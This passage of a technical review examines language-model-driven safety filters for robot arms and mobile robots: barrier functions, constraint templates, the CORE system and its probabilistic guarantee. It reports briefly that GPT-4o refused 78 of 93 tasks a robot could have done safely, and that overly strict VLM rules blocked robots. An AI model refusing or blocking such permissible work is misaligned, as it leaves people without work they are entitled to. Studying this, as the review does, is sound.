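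Steep superquadrics can also make the optimisation infeasible. In *SQ-CBF*, Zhao, Brunke and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded collision-avoidance runs with superquadrics around both the robot and the obstacles. The raw function took values from about 10⁵ to 10¹⁷ in one run. Across two sets of ten runs, the quadratic program had no solution in 27.3% and 51.9% of instances on average, which would leave the filter without a certified command to send. Comparing two superquadrics is harder than evaluating one at the gripper's position, so these percentages do not apply directly to the 2024 system.

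Zhao and colleagues replace the raw function with the distance between the two shapes, which a standard collision-checking algorithm computes quickly. The program then had a solution at every step, and the robot completed all 20 runs. Distance also makes the approach limit easier to interpret. In their filter α(h) = 2h, so a part of the robot that is 5 cm from its safety margin may approach it at up to 10 cm/s, whatever the obstacle's shape.

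### Rotation as a penalty

A gripper can spill a cup by tipping it, even if the cup crosses no spatial boundary. Brunke and colleagues first write the pose rule as a hard limit on how far the gripper may turn from its orientation at pick-up. They then replace the limit with a penalty, because combining it with all the other constraints could leave the optimization problem with no solution.

The penalty has one term for turning away from the original orientation and another for turning quickly. Its weight is zero when the gripper may rotate freely. A simplified case with only the term for speed shows what a penalty can achieve. If the operator commands a turning rate ω₀ and the weight is w, the program minimises

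(ω − ω₀)² + wω²

and the answer is ω = ω₀/(1 + w). A weight of 3 cuts the rotation to a quarter of the command, and no finite weight cuts it to zero. The term for orientation pulls the cup back upright, but an operator who keeps commanding a tilt can still hold the cup at an angle. The collision constraints also take priority, so the filter may tip the cup to keep the arm from hitting something.

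The preprint called this answer "rotation locked", but the journal version's term, "constrained rotation", is more accurate. In the test with the books, the gripper's median turning speed was 75.39% lower with the cup of water than with the dry sponge. A cup tipped slowly can still spill, however, and the barrier guarantee does not cover rotation.

### Forty trajectories per method

In the main experiment, a person steered the arm by remote control in three scenes. The researchers tested eight combinations of scene and held object, including one with an empty gripper. They compared no filter, a filter with only the geometric constraints, and the full semantic filter, and recorded five trajectories per combination, or 40 for each method. The table gives the mean share of time steps at which the robot violated any semantic or geometric constraint.

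| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.37% | 64.98% | 0.00% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65.21% | 51.33% | 0.00% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59.40% | 41.90% | 0.00% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
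| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50.33% | 49.89% | 0.00% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49.07% | 30.85% | 0.00% |

With the cup of water near the books, the geometric filter made little difference. The rates varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 23.51 percentage points without a filter and 33.42 with the geometric one. Five trajectories are therefore too few to show that 64.98% is lower than 70.37%, although the drop to zero is clear.

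For the journal version, the researchers also tested the filter on learned policies in a kitchen. They trained one policy for each of five transport tasks that ended in a hazard, such as a metal cup in a microwave, a spray can on a stove or a fork near a power strip. The semantic filter kept the barrier values on the safe side, whereas the geometric filter let the arm continue. In the microwave task, the semantic filter therefore stops the arm before it can finish. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues handle such cases in a separate step, in which their model decides whether to refuse the task before it looks for hazards that the arm can steer around.

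In a small user study on moving a bottle, the filter did not slow operators down. They completed 132 transports an hour with it and 120 without it. Violations took up 0% of the time with the filter and 5% without it.

Brunke and colleagues gave the system the shapes of the robot and the held objects in advance. All these scenes were static except for the object the robot was moving. If someone slid the laptop across the table after the mapping, the forbidden column would stay where the laptop had been. They leave changing scenes to future work.

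The constraints also switch on when the robot picks up the cup and off when it puts the cup down, as the project page shows in a scene with 17 objects. If the cup starts on a pile of books, it is already inside the "above books" region when the gripper closes, so forward invariance does not apply.

### What a zero violation rate measures

The journal version defines the semantic safe set as the positions where h is at least zero for every pair on the language model's list, and the table counts the time steps outside this set. Brunke and colleagues describe the result as covering "any semantic constraints generated by our synthesis module". They measured violations only against these constraints, without an independent record of what people would consider harmful.

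The semantic filter's 0.00% violation rate is measured against the same constraints the filter enforces, so it does not reflect errors in those constraints. If GPT-4o had failed to list the laptop as a hazard for the cup of water, there would be no column above the keyboard, and the arm could carry the cup straight over it without raising the rate. If the model had wrongly forbidden the sponge from passing over the books, the unfiltered rate would have gone up and the semantic filter would still have scored 0.00%. Errors in the map are missed too, because a column placed 10 cm too far to the left is also the column used for scoring. The unfiltered rate of 70.37% also depends on the model's answers, and since their precision on the benchmark was 60%, some of those violations may have been harmless. Tipping the cup does not count as leaving the safe set either, because the formal definition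 includes only positions.

The zeros do provide evidence about enforcement, because the filter could have failed. The barrier theorem assumes continuous control and exact tracking, while a real arm gets a new command 45 times a second and follows it imperfectly. Only five of the eight combinations, or 25 trajectories, test the semantic constraints, since the geometric filter already scored zero in the other three. A filter that failed on one trajectory in nine would still produce 25 clean ones about 5% of the time.

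The evidence about the language model's judgment comes from the prompt benchmark, which used different cases from the robot trials. A test of the whole system would have people mark the harmful regions independently and score the arm's path against them. Lee and colleagues did this for their motion planner in simulation, with reference regions that the planner could not see. In the laptop scene, the highest risk along the path fell from 0.999 for a planner that only avoided collisions to 0.691 for theirs, but the path still crossed space that the human reference marked as risky. They supplied the object labels by hand, so recognition errors could not affect the result.

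Sosa Guzmán and colleagues counted a violation whenever the cup passed over the laptop, regardless of the model's output. One of their baselines, based on an idea from Brunke and colleagues, gives GPT-4o a text description of the scene instead of the image. In simulation, this baseline safely moved the cup next to the laptop in 6.7% of runs, compared with 60% for their own system, which uses the image, and 10% for simple obstacle avoidance with no hazard reasoning.

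Part of the gap comes from unfinished tasks, as the text baseline completed only 23.3% of its runs. The baseline also differs from the 2024 system in how it describes the scene and enforces constraints, so 6.7% is not an estimate of how that system would perform. The result does suggest that a text description can lose details that matter, as when the name "laptop" leaves out whether the lid is open or shut.

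Simulators can also measure harm directly. *OopsieVerse* (2026) calculates damage to objects in a simulated home from contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquids. Water reaching a laptop could count as damage even if a language model had not listed the laptop as a hazard.

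## Instructions translated into distance and speed limits

People often want a robot to behave differently near something without banning it from the area, as in "move slowly near the sofa". Santos and colleagues' system can only mark more of the floor as forbidden. Brunke and colleagues' system has a "caution" label, but the shape of the fitted region determines the actual speed. Feng and colleagues' system for wheeled robots, released in November 2025, uses GPT-4o to turn each instruction into explicit numbers, such as a distance in metres and a top speed.

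### Filling in the template

GPT-4o receives the instruction, a description of the robot's abilities, some worked examples and a template with five fields:

- type of constraint
- object
- buffer distance
- maximum speed
- maximum turning rate

Some instructions include numerical limits, such as "Maintain 0.25 m margin from cars". For "move slowly near the sofa", the model has to choose the limits. A buffer of 1 m and a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s would be reasonable, and the examples below use these values. "Fruits can fall from the trees" contains no command, so the model has to infer that the robot should keep away from the ground under the trees.

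The prompt tells GPT-4o to ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another. The robot keeps a list of active rules, each with its own map of the object it applies to. Feng and colleagues cap the length of this list but do not explain which rule the robot drops when the list is full. Dropping an old rule would remove a protection that someone had asked for.

### Finding the sofa

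The system combines two image models to locate the object. *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts* (Lüddecke and Ecker, 2021) introduces the first, CLIPSeg, which adds a small network to CLIP. CLIPSeg accepts any phrase and marks the matching pixels, but its outlines are rough, probably in part because CLIP processes images in squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The second, Mask2Former, divides the whole image into regions with accurate edges but cannot match them to a free-form phrase.

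Feng and colleagues keep a Mask2Former region if its overlap score with the CLIPSeg area exceeds a threshold. The score is the shared area divided by the combined area, counting shared pixels once. Suppose CLIPSeg marks 10,000 pixels, and the sofa region of 8,000 pixels lies entirely inside them. The sofa scores 0.8. A floor region of 50,000 pixels that shares the other 2,000 scores only about 0.03, so the system drops it. The method could struggle with several objects. If CLIPSeg marks four equal chairs and Mask2Former separates them, each chair scores at most 0.25, and a threshold above that would drop all four.

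The system uses depth readings to convert the remaining pixels into points in space, then merges points from successive images and flattens them onto a floor map. Flattening also handles the instruction "don't go beneath the table", because the tabletop's points land on the floor below it. A laser scanner that sweeps at a single height may detect only the table's legs.

### Margins for distance and speed

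Let d be the robot's distance from the object, b the buffer, v the robot's speed and v_max the speed limit. The margin functions are

exclusion zone: g = d − b

speed limit: g = v_max − v

conditional rule: g = max { d − b, v_max − v }

If turning is also limited, the smaller of the speed and turning margins replaces v_max − v. Feng and colleagues list the conditional form under vague instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", but "move slowly near the sofa" needs it too, because the plain speed limit would slow the robot everywhere in the house.

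For the sofa, the conditional margin is max { d − 1, 0.5 − v }.

| Robot's state | d − 1 | 0.5 − v | Larger of the two | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m away at 1.2 m/s | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 m away at 0.3 m/s | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.6 m away at 0.3 m/s | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.6 m away at 1.2 m/s | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | No |

The larger value is negative only if both values are, so the robot must be far away or slow. Taking the minimum would require it to be far away and slow, which would forbid three of the four states in the table instead of only the near and fast one. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about changing quantities, also uses the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and" (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026, *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*). Like Santos and colleagues, Feng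 and colleagues use a minimum to combine all the active rules and the ordinary obstacles.

Their printed formula subtracts the buffer from the whole margin, including the speed part. With a 1 m buffer and a 0.5 m/s limit, this would forbid even a stationary robot near the sofa, because 0.5 − 0 − 1 is negative. The formulas above subtract the buffer from the distance only.

### Scoring possible futures

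A positive margin does not mean that the robot can keep it positive. The simulated robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s takes (1.5² − 0.5²)/(2 × 3) = 0.33 m, so a robot driving straight at the sofa at top speed has to start braking at least 1.33 m away. If it starts braking at 1.2 m, the margin is still 0.2, but even with full braking the robot enters the 1 m zone too fast and the margin falls as low as about −0.11.

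The safety score captures this:

V(x) = max over action sequences of the smallest g during the next H steps

It is a version of the HJ value function with a short horizon and no disturbance. The computer cannot try every sequence, so it samples 50 around the current best, simulates them and keeps the one with the highest worst-case margin. It then repeats this once, starting from the new best sequence.

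Sampling too few sequences can make the score too low but not too high, because the modelled robot could follow every sampled sequence. The short horizon can make it too high, because a plan can look safe for H steps and fail on the next one.

Feng and colleagues state that their method does not formally guarantee continued safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, notes that a predictive filter's guarantee depends on requiring every plan to end in a safe state. Their filter does not require this. Its random sampling may also miss a safe plan, although they reduce this risk by starting each search from the previous best sequence.

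They argue that the robot is safe in practice because it can stop within a few steps. This is reasonable for a wheeled robot. It can stop from top speed in half a second, over about 0.38 m, and while it stands still outside every exclusion zone, it satisfies any rule the template can express. Safety would be guaranteed for a fixed map and an exact model if every plan had to end at such a standstill and the robot followed the previous plan whenever a search failed.

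### Switching and blending

Feng and colleagues built two filters on this score, adapting designs from *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023). The switching filter keeps the nominal action if its score is above 0.25, and otherwise takes the first action of the safest sequence found. The value 0.25 is the robot's radius in metres. But the score mixes metres with metres per second, so near the sofa the same threshold is a margin of 0.25 m/s below the speed limit. With a limit of 0.5 m/s, the filter would override the nominal action at half the permitted speed.

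The blending filter scores 25 candidate actions and picks the one closest to the nominal action among those that satisfy

V(action) − V ≥ −γV

with γ = 5. If no candidate qualifies, it uses the safest sequence. Applied to a single time step, this condition would be far too loose. From a score of 0.2, it would accept an action that led to −0.8. The setting makes sense if γ is a rate per second. Over one control step of 1/20 of a second, the score could then fall by at most a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15.

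Blending took 10 milliseconds on average and switching took 2, both well within a 50-millisecond control step. Blending gave smoother speeds under instructions such as "move slowly near the bed", but made less difference for exclusion zones.

### Results by type of instruction

Feng and colleagues tested the system in 12 simulated indoor and outdoor scenes, with five runs per instruction. The robot had perfect position estimates and noise-free sensors. It received every instruction at the start and had 35 seconds to reach its goal.

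They compared it with a geometric filter that accounted only for solid obstacles, and with a reimplementation of Santos and colleagues' method. The reimplementation kept the original's object detector but replaced HJ reachability with Feng and colleagues' predictive filter. The comparison therefore tests how well the two language methods locate hazards, not which kind of filter is better.

The exclusion-zone instructions included "avoid rugs" and "avoid swimming pool". The robot obeyed them from start to finish in 100% of runs with Feng and colleagues' system, 70% with the reimplementation and 25% with the geometric filter. Oversized exclusion zones kept it from reaching the goal in time in 5% of runs with their system and 45% with the reimplementation.

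The table gives the results for the other types. Success means the robot reached its goal and satisfied all constraints, while semantic safety covers only the semantic constraints.

| Instruction type | Runs | Success | Semantic safety | Geometric filter: success | Geometric filter: semantic safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not going beneath objects | 25 | 92% | 100% | 52% | 80% |
| Keeping a set distance | 10 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
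| Moving slowly | 30 | 90% | 93% | 10% | 17% |
| Combined rules | 15 | 73% | 93% | 20% | 33% |
| Vague instructions | 10 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The reimplementation could handle only the first of these types, with 80% success and 96% semantic safety. It cannot represent "beneath", but it projects its boxes down to the floor, which happens to protect the right area.

Across all 110 runs, including those with exclusion zones, the new system's percentages correspond to 3 semantic violations and 14 timeouts, so it failed mostly by not arriving in time. None of the 10 runs with vague instructions broke the intended rule, but four timed out, two because of oversized regions and two because the filter kept overriding the planner although a route existed. The lower success rate with combined rules is unsurprising, since two independent rules that each succeed 90% of the time would both succeed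 in 81% of runs, and 15 runs are too few to distinguish 81% from the observed 73%.

The route planner also received the forbidden regions, and Feng and colleagues did not test the planner without the filter. The results therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

Even a small overestimate of a region's size can block the robot. To keep 0.25 m from a rug on one side and a wall on the other, the robot's centre needs a gap at least 0.5 m wide. A gap of 0.8 m leaves 0.3 m to spare, so a region that extends 0.3 m too far blocks the robot. If the instruction also asks for a 0.25 m buffer, an error of 5 cm is enough. The system asks clarifying questions only when GPT-4o reads the instruction, before the robot has a map of the region, so it would not tell the user later if the rug appeared to fill the hallway.

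Feng and colleagues also ran the system on a TurtleBot 2, a small research robot, in a cluttered office with the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". With the geometric filter, the robot tried to take a shortcut under the desk. The reimplementation marked too much of the floor as off-limits and timed out. The new system reached the goal without going under the desk, despite noisy depth readings and drift in the robot's position estimate. The test covered one instruction in one room, and Feng and colleagues did not report a success rate over repeated runs.

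### When the model should ask

Feng and colleagues tested the parsing separately by giving GPT-4o each of 12 instructions five times. It filled in the template correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and returned a request for clarification in the other eight. However, all 12 instructions came from the simulations, and the template had suitable fields for them.

Models do not always ask for missing details when they should. In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) had six people rate how well images of tidied scenes matched what the person had wanted. Images that Gemini 2.0 produced directly from vague requests scored 1.40 out of 5. When a chatbot first asked questions and passed the answers to Gemini, the score rose to 2.97. These models were from early 2025, but *CLEAT* (2026) trains software agents to ask for missing details, and its agent still asked on only 85.6% of underspecified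 instructions.

Feng and colleagues let GPT-4o decide whether to ask the user. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical rule instead. The system translates an instruction into a logical formula piece by piece, and a language model answers several times at each step. Using examples with known translations, the system sets a cut-off for which answers are plausible enough to keep. If more than one remains, a second model narrows the options, and the user chooses if more than one is still left. In one test, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The user sets the translation success rate in advance, but it is guaranteed only for instructions similar to the examples.

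### What the template leaves out

A person can read an entry such as "sofa, 1 m, 0.5 m/s" and correct the distance without knowing anything about the filter. Ordinary code can check the entry too, for instance by rejecting a negative distance. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi and Vishnunandan L.N., 2026) applies this idea to whole commands, using a system that extracts safety-related properties from a command and then applies fixed rules to accept or reject the command.

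Such checks can miss a rule that is correctly formatted but wrong. If the model writes "chair" instead of "sofa", every field still has a valid entry. Forcing a model to follow a template can also cause errors. In a calendar task in *The Constraint Tax* (2026), small language models always produced output in the right format, but strictly enforcing the format lowered the accuracy of the resulting actions by 43.5 percentage points. These models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4o, but it matters for a robot that runs a small model on board.

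A formal rule can be checked by translating it back into English and having a language model compare the result with the original instruction. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on two formal languages. It ranked a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one about 63% of the time for signal temporal logic and 87% of the time for a language of spatial relations, compared with 50% for guessing.

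The template has no matching field for some instructions. Feng and colleagues use "be quiet around the patient's bed" as an example of a vague instruction, but the template can express it only as a distance or a speed limit. A loud robot vacuum would satisfy the speed limit if it moved past the bed slowly enough.

Feng and colleagues' template also has no field for an instruction such as "Pass the car on the left." *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a field for the side on which to pass. Another field marks whether the robot may drive through something, so that it can push through a curtain that its laser scanner detects as an obstacle. This field adds a risk, because a parsing error could remove a real obstacle from the map. The speed field in *NORM-Nav* offers only slow, normal and fast, whereas Feng and colleagues' template takes a number. In simulation, the *NORM-Nav* robot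 completed 90% of tasks that combined several kinds of instruction, compared with 30% for the best alternative.

Neither template can express "stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry". Signal temporal logic can express rules about time, but the translation then depends more on the exact structure of the sentence. Fushimi and colleagues give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which may or may not allow the robot to cross A on its way to B. Their method keeps both readings, and they suggest showing the user the path each would produce. Feng and colleagues expect to cover more kinds of instruction by adding fields to their template. Each new field would need its own margin function, and a rule about time would also need a filter that tracks what has already happened.

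## A robot that infers safety rules from its own camera

Feng and colleagues' robot slows down near a sofa only if someone has mentioned the sofa. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar hospital may have nobody to warn it about a wet-floor sign around the next corner. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CORE that needs neither a map nor a list of hazards. The robot starts with a general guideline, such as "follow the social norms of pedestrians", and a VLM works out specific rules from the camera images as the robot drives.

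### From a line of cones to a barrier

The VLM describes safe and unsafe regions with four operators, each applied to one kind of object or surface.

| Operator | Pixels it selects | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| ON | The surface | Pavement is safe, grass is not |
| NEAR | The object itself | Solid obstacles |
| AROUND | The object and a band around it | Wet-floor sign, person |
| BETWEEN | The objects and the gaps between them | Line of traffic cones |

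The prompt describes general categories, such as things that signal danger nearby and surfaces meant for travel, without naming particular objects. It also explains when to use each operator. For BETWEEN, the model has to judge how objects are arranged. The gaps between cones are unsafe if the cones form a line that blocks a path, but not if they are scattered. The model writes a short justification before it lists the regions.

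For a row of cones across a warehouse aisle, a correct answer would be

unsafe: NEAR(cone), BETWEEN(cone)

safe: ON(floor)

A segmentation model, SAM3, finds the cone and floor pixels. For BETWEEN, the system computes the convex hull of the cone pixels, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. It then removes the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and treats everything outside the remaining safe area as unsafe. The robot therefore stays off grass even if no rule covers grass. This default doesn't protect the robot from hazards on the floor. If the rules omit a wet-floor sign, the floor around it still counts as safe under ON(floor).

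Depth readings turn the pixels into points in space, which the system sorts into a flat grid of 20 cm cells. Each cell counts its safe and unsafe points, and the system estimates

probability that the cell is safe = safe points / all points

The robot may enter a cell if this value is at least 0.5. Suppose the VLM misses the cones in one image, and a cell between two of them gets 40 safe points. If the next answer is correct and adds 60 unsafe points, the value drops to 0.4 and the cell becomes forbidden. If the correct answer adds only 40 unsafe points, the value is exactly 0.5 and the cell stays open.

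The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of the safe cells, negative outside them, and the filter enforces

ḣ ≥ −0.25h

From 1 m away, the robot may therefore approach the cones at up to 0.25 m/s. Ravichandran and colleagues model a robot that sets its velocity directly. Standing still therefore satisfies the rule anywhere in the safe set, so the quadratic program always has a solution there.

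The system draws regions in the image, so their real size depends on the viewing distance. AROUND widens an object's outline by about 25 pixels on each side. With the simulated camera, that is about 64 cm per side for an object 7 m away but only 27 cm for one 3 m away. The buffer shrinks as the robot approaches, whereas a distance in Feng and colleagues' template stays fixed in metres. BETWEEN can also cover too much. If another cone stands on the far side of the hall, the region stretches to include it.

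### Map updates and the robot's position

A barrier proof normally assumes a fixed function h, but CORE changes h as new images arrive. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume that while the robot is in the safe set, no update reclassifies its current position as unsafe. An update may cut the margin from 3 m to 10 cm, since the modelled robot can stop at once. (A later section covers real robots, which need room to stop.) An update from 3 m to −10 cm would break the assumption, because the robot would already be inside the hazard when the system recognised it.

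The filter cannot enforce this assumption, which holds only if the VLM and the grounding step find each hazard before the robot reaches it. On average, the VLM takes 4.37 seconds per answer and grounding takes another 0.75 seconds. The system also discards points less than 3 m away, because nearby objects block the view and make the VLM's answers less reliable, and points beyond 7 m, because the depth estimates are poor there. A hazard can therefore enter the map only while it is between 3 and 7 m away, so a person who steps out 2 m in front of the robot is not added.

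### Results in simulation and on a Spot robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE on twelve tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor residential area. In six tasks, the nominal controller steered the robot into a hazard, for example through a line of cones, close to a working forklift or across grass. In the other six, the planned route was safe, and the filter only had to let the robot through. They ran each task five times from random starting positions, for 60 trials per method.

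The "rules written beforehand" in the table came from a language model given the same prompt before the robot set off, but no images. The oracle received the correct rules for each scene.

| Method | All tasks | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written beforehand | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Geometric filter | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

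CORE failed three trials, none because of the filter. In two, the VLM did not supply the right rule in time. In one of these, it listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image. The third was a grounding failure, in which noisy depth readings created a false obstacle that blocked a safe route.

The method with rules written beforehand failed 26 trials because of wrong or missing rules and one because of grounding. Its rules were generic, such as avoiding "hazard indicators", and helped only where the hazard was obvious. Ravichandran and colleagues liken this method to earlier systems that take their rules in advance, including those of Santos et al., Feng et al. and Brunke et al. The comparison seems unfair to the Santos and Feng systems, in which someone familiar with the site specifies the actual hazard. The oracle is a closer match for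 those two, and it succeeded in two more trials than CORE. The experiment therefore shows that CORE, without help from such a person, can do nearly as well as a system that has it.

CORE then ran on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 trials (86.6%), with two failures each in the safe and unsafe tasks. The geometric filter again completed every safe task and prevented no violations. In one safe task, the VLM's rules were too strict and blocked the robot. The other three failures were grounding errors, in which the system misplaced a region or misidentified an object. These errors caused both of CORE's violations on the real robot, whereas missing rules caused both in simulation.

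In all these tests, each scene had one correct set of rules. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues object that CORE would infer the same hazards whatever job the robot was doing. A robot sent to mop up a spill, for example, has to go past the wet-floor sign that a delivery robot should avoid. Their own system for robot arms gives the VLM the task along with the image.

### Comparing models and prompts

To choose a VLM, Ravichandran and colleagues collected 100 images from their experimental setup and checked whether each model named the correct safe and unsafe regions. They considered only open-weight models and compressed them to run on limited hardware. They also tested the chosen model, Gemma 3 27B, without the rules for using the operators and without the written justification.

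| Model and prompt | Safe regions correct | Unsafe regions correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no operator rules | 90% | 80% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no justification | 61% | 77% | 2.8 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |

Llava 13B scored zero because it answered in ordinary prose instead of the required format. Qwen3-VL spent much longer reasoning than the others but was less accurate than Gemma 3 27B. Leaving out the justification saved 1.3 seconds, but the model then labeled far more safe regions as unsafe, which would block the robot from floor it could use.

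The form of the answer mattered even more in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' tests. They gave GPT-4o an image with each task, and it rejected 78 of 93 tasks that a robot could have done safely by changing its path. When they had it answer by calling predefined safety functions, it rejected none of them.

These Gemma models date from 2025, and some newer models miss far fewer hazards. GPT-6 missed 2.5% of hazards in Sosa Guzmán and colleagues' comparison on tabletop scenes.

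### A bound on missed hazards

CORE includes a theorem about how often the robot enters an unsafe region it failed to detect. Let r be the distance from the robot to the nearest undetected unsafe region. The detection function m(r) is a cautious estimate of the probability that one new look detects an unsafe region at that distance.

If each look independently detects a hazard at distance r with probability m(r), then k looks all miss it with probability (1 − m(r))^k. Suppose m is 0.9 at 1 m and 0.5 at 4 m. Two looks both miss the near hazard 1% of the time and the far one 25% of the time. If the two positions were equally likely at first and two looks find nothing, the far position becomes 25 times as likely as the near one. Repeated looks that find nothing therefore move the expected position of any remaining hazard farther away.

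The proof expresses this with an inverse distance,

Y = c/(r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants. Y grows as the undetected hazard gets closer and equals c/ℓ when the robot reaches it. With c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 m, Y is 0.24 at 4 m, 0.91 at 1 m and 10 on arrival. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the expected value of Y falls with each additional look from the same place, because detection gets easier at short range.

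Let δ be the total risk that the designer accepts. Part of it, γ, covers contexts in which the VLM cannot be trusted to detect the hazard at all. The rest covers hazards that the VLM could have detected but missed. The robot must take enough looks to keep

expected value of Y ≤ c(δ − γ)/ℓ

With δ − γ = 0.1 and the constants above, the limit is 1. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 10 or more in at most a tenth of cases. So at any one moment, the robot has at most a 10% chance of being inside an undetected hazard.

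That is too weak for a whole trip, since the robot must stay safe at every moment. The theorem therefore uses Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times together. It applies to a non-negative quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value:

probability that Y ever reaches a ≤ (starting value of Y)/a

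*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a short proof that stops the process when it first crosses the threshold. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with €1 and plays only fair or losing games without borrowing. No rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average above €1. If the chance of ever reaching €10 were 20%, the gambler could stop there and average at least €2, which is impossible. The same calculation rules out any chance above 10%.

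The last step adds the two kinds of risk. The VLM fails completely in at most a fraction γ of contexts, and in the others the robot enters an undetected hazard with probability at most δ − γ, so the total risk is at most δ.

The condition on the next value is essential. If Y equals 10 in a different tenth of all runs at each step and 0 in the rest, its average is always 1, yet after ten steps every run has reached 10. In a footnote, Ravichandran and colleagues concede that Y may be allowed to grow when it is small, and appeal to a wider class called e-processes, to which Ville's inequality also applies. But the definition in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) requires the limit on the average to hold at every stopping time, including the first moment Y reaches 10. The last line of CORE's proof starts from a limit at each fixed time step,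 which is not enough.

### Repeated looks and shared errors

Gemma 3 27B identified unsafe regions correctly in 85% of cases. The chance of three looks all missing a hazard would be 0.15³, or about 0.3%, if the model's errors were independent, but still 15% if the three looks always succeeded or failed together.

Even partly shared errors can remove most of the benefit of repeated looks. Suppose 10 of those 15 percentage points come from hazards the model never recognises, such as a sign in an unfamiliar design, and the other 5 come from chance. Three looks remove almost all of the chance errors, but the total falls only to about 10%.

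Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from one camera frame to the next, while those caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface recur in every frame. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A car could avoid a crash even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

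CORE's errors seem to lie between these extremes. In the failed simulation trials, later answers contained the right rule but came too late. The VLM also recognised the wet-floor sign in the other four trials of that task. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for repeated errors by assigning the worst contexts to γ and choosing a cautious m(r) for the rest.

Assumptions about shared errors can change which model looks safer. At 0.35 m/s, the robot takes 11.4 seconds to cover 4 m. Gemma 3 12B can answer five times in that time, and the 27B model twice. If errors are independent, the probability of missing a hazard every time is 0.4% (0.33⁵) for the 12B model and 2.3% (0.15²) for the 27B model. If errors are fully shared, the probabilities are 33% and 15%. Ravichandran and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

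### The 90% certificate

Ravichandran and colleagues use the theorem to certify that 90% of trajectories will be safe, provided that their detection function is correct. They start from the 85% score on the 100 images and lower it to 75% to allow for the small sample. This allowance is reasonable, because Salay and colleagues' formula for sampling error gives a 99% interval of about 9 percentage points either side of 85%.

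However, the formula assumes a representative sample of separate cases. The images came from the same setup as the experiments, so the score is weak evidence of performance in a new building. Several images of the same scene may also share an error. If the 100 images behaved like a dozen independent ones, the interval would be almost three times as wide. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) addresses this problem by computing its main results per recording rather than per frame. Methods that calibrate without assuming a particular error distribution, covered in a later section, also need calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

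The score also covers only the VLM's answers, but the theorem requires the probability that the whole system detects an unsafe region, including finding it in the image and placing it on the map. The calibration therefore leaves out the kind of error that caused both violations on the Spot.

For the certificate, the researchers consider a robot that drives straight at a hazard from 4 m away at 0.35 m/s and gets three looks. After cancelling c, their condition becomes

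P(all looks miss) + Σ P(first detected at rᵢ) × ℓ/(rᵢ + ℓ) ≤ δ − γ

The sum covers the second and third looks, at 2.7 and 1.3 m, and its terms are small because ℓ is 0.1 m. If each look independently has a 75% chance of detecting the hazard, the robot misses it on all three 1.6% of the time. The left side is then about 2.6%, which is below 10%.

That result depends heavily on independence. In the main text, a third of the allowed risk goes to γ, but the appendix calculation sets γ to zero, so it reserves nothing for contexts in which the VLM always fails. Ravichandran and colleagues call this assumption "not conservative". They note that if the VLM fails completely in 25% of contexts and works perfectly in the others, the guarantee falls to 75%.

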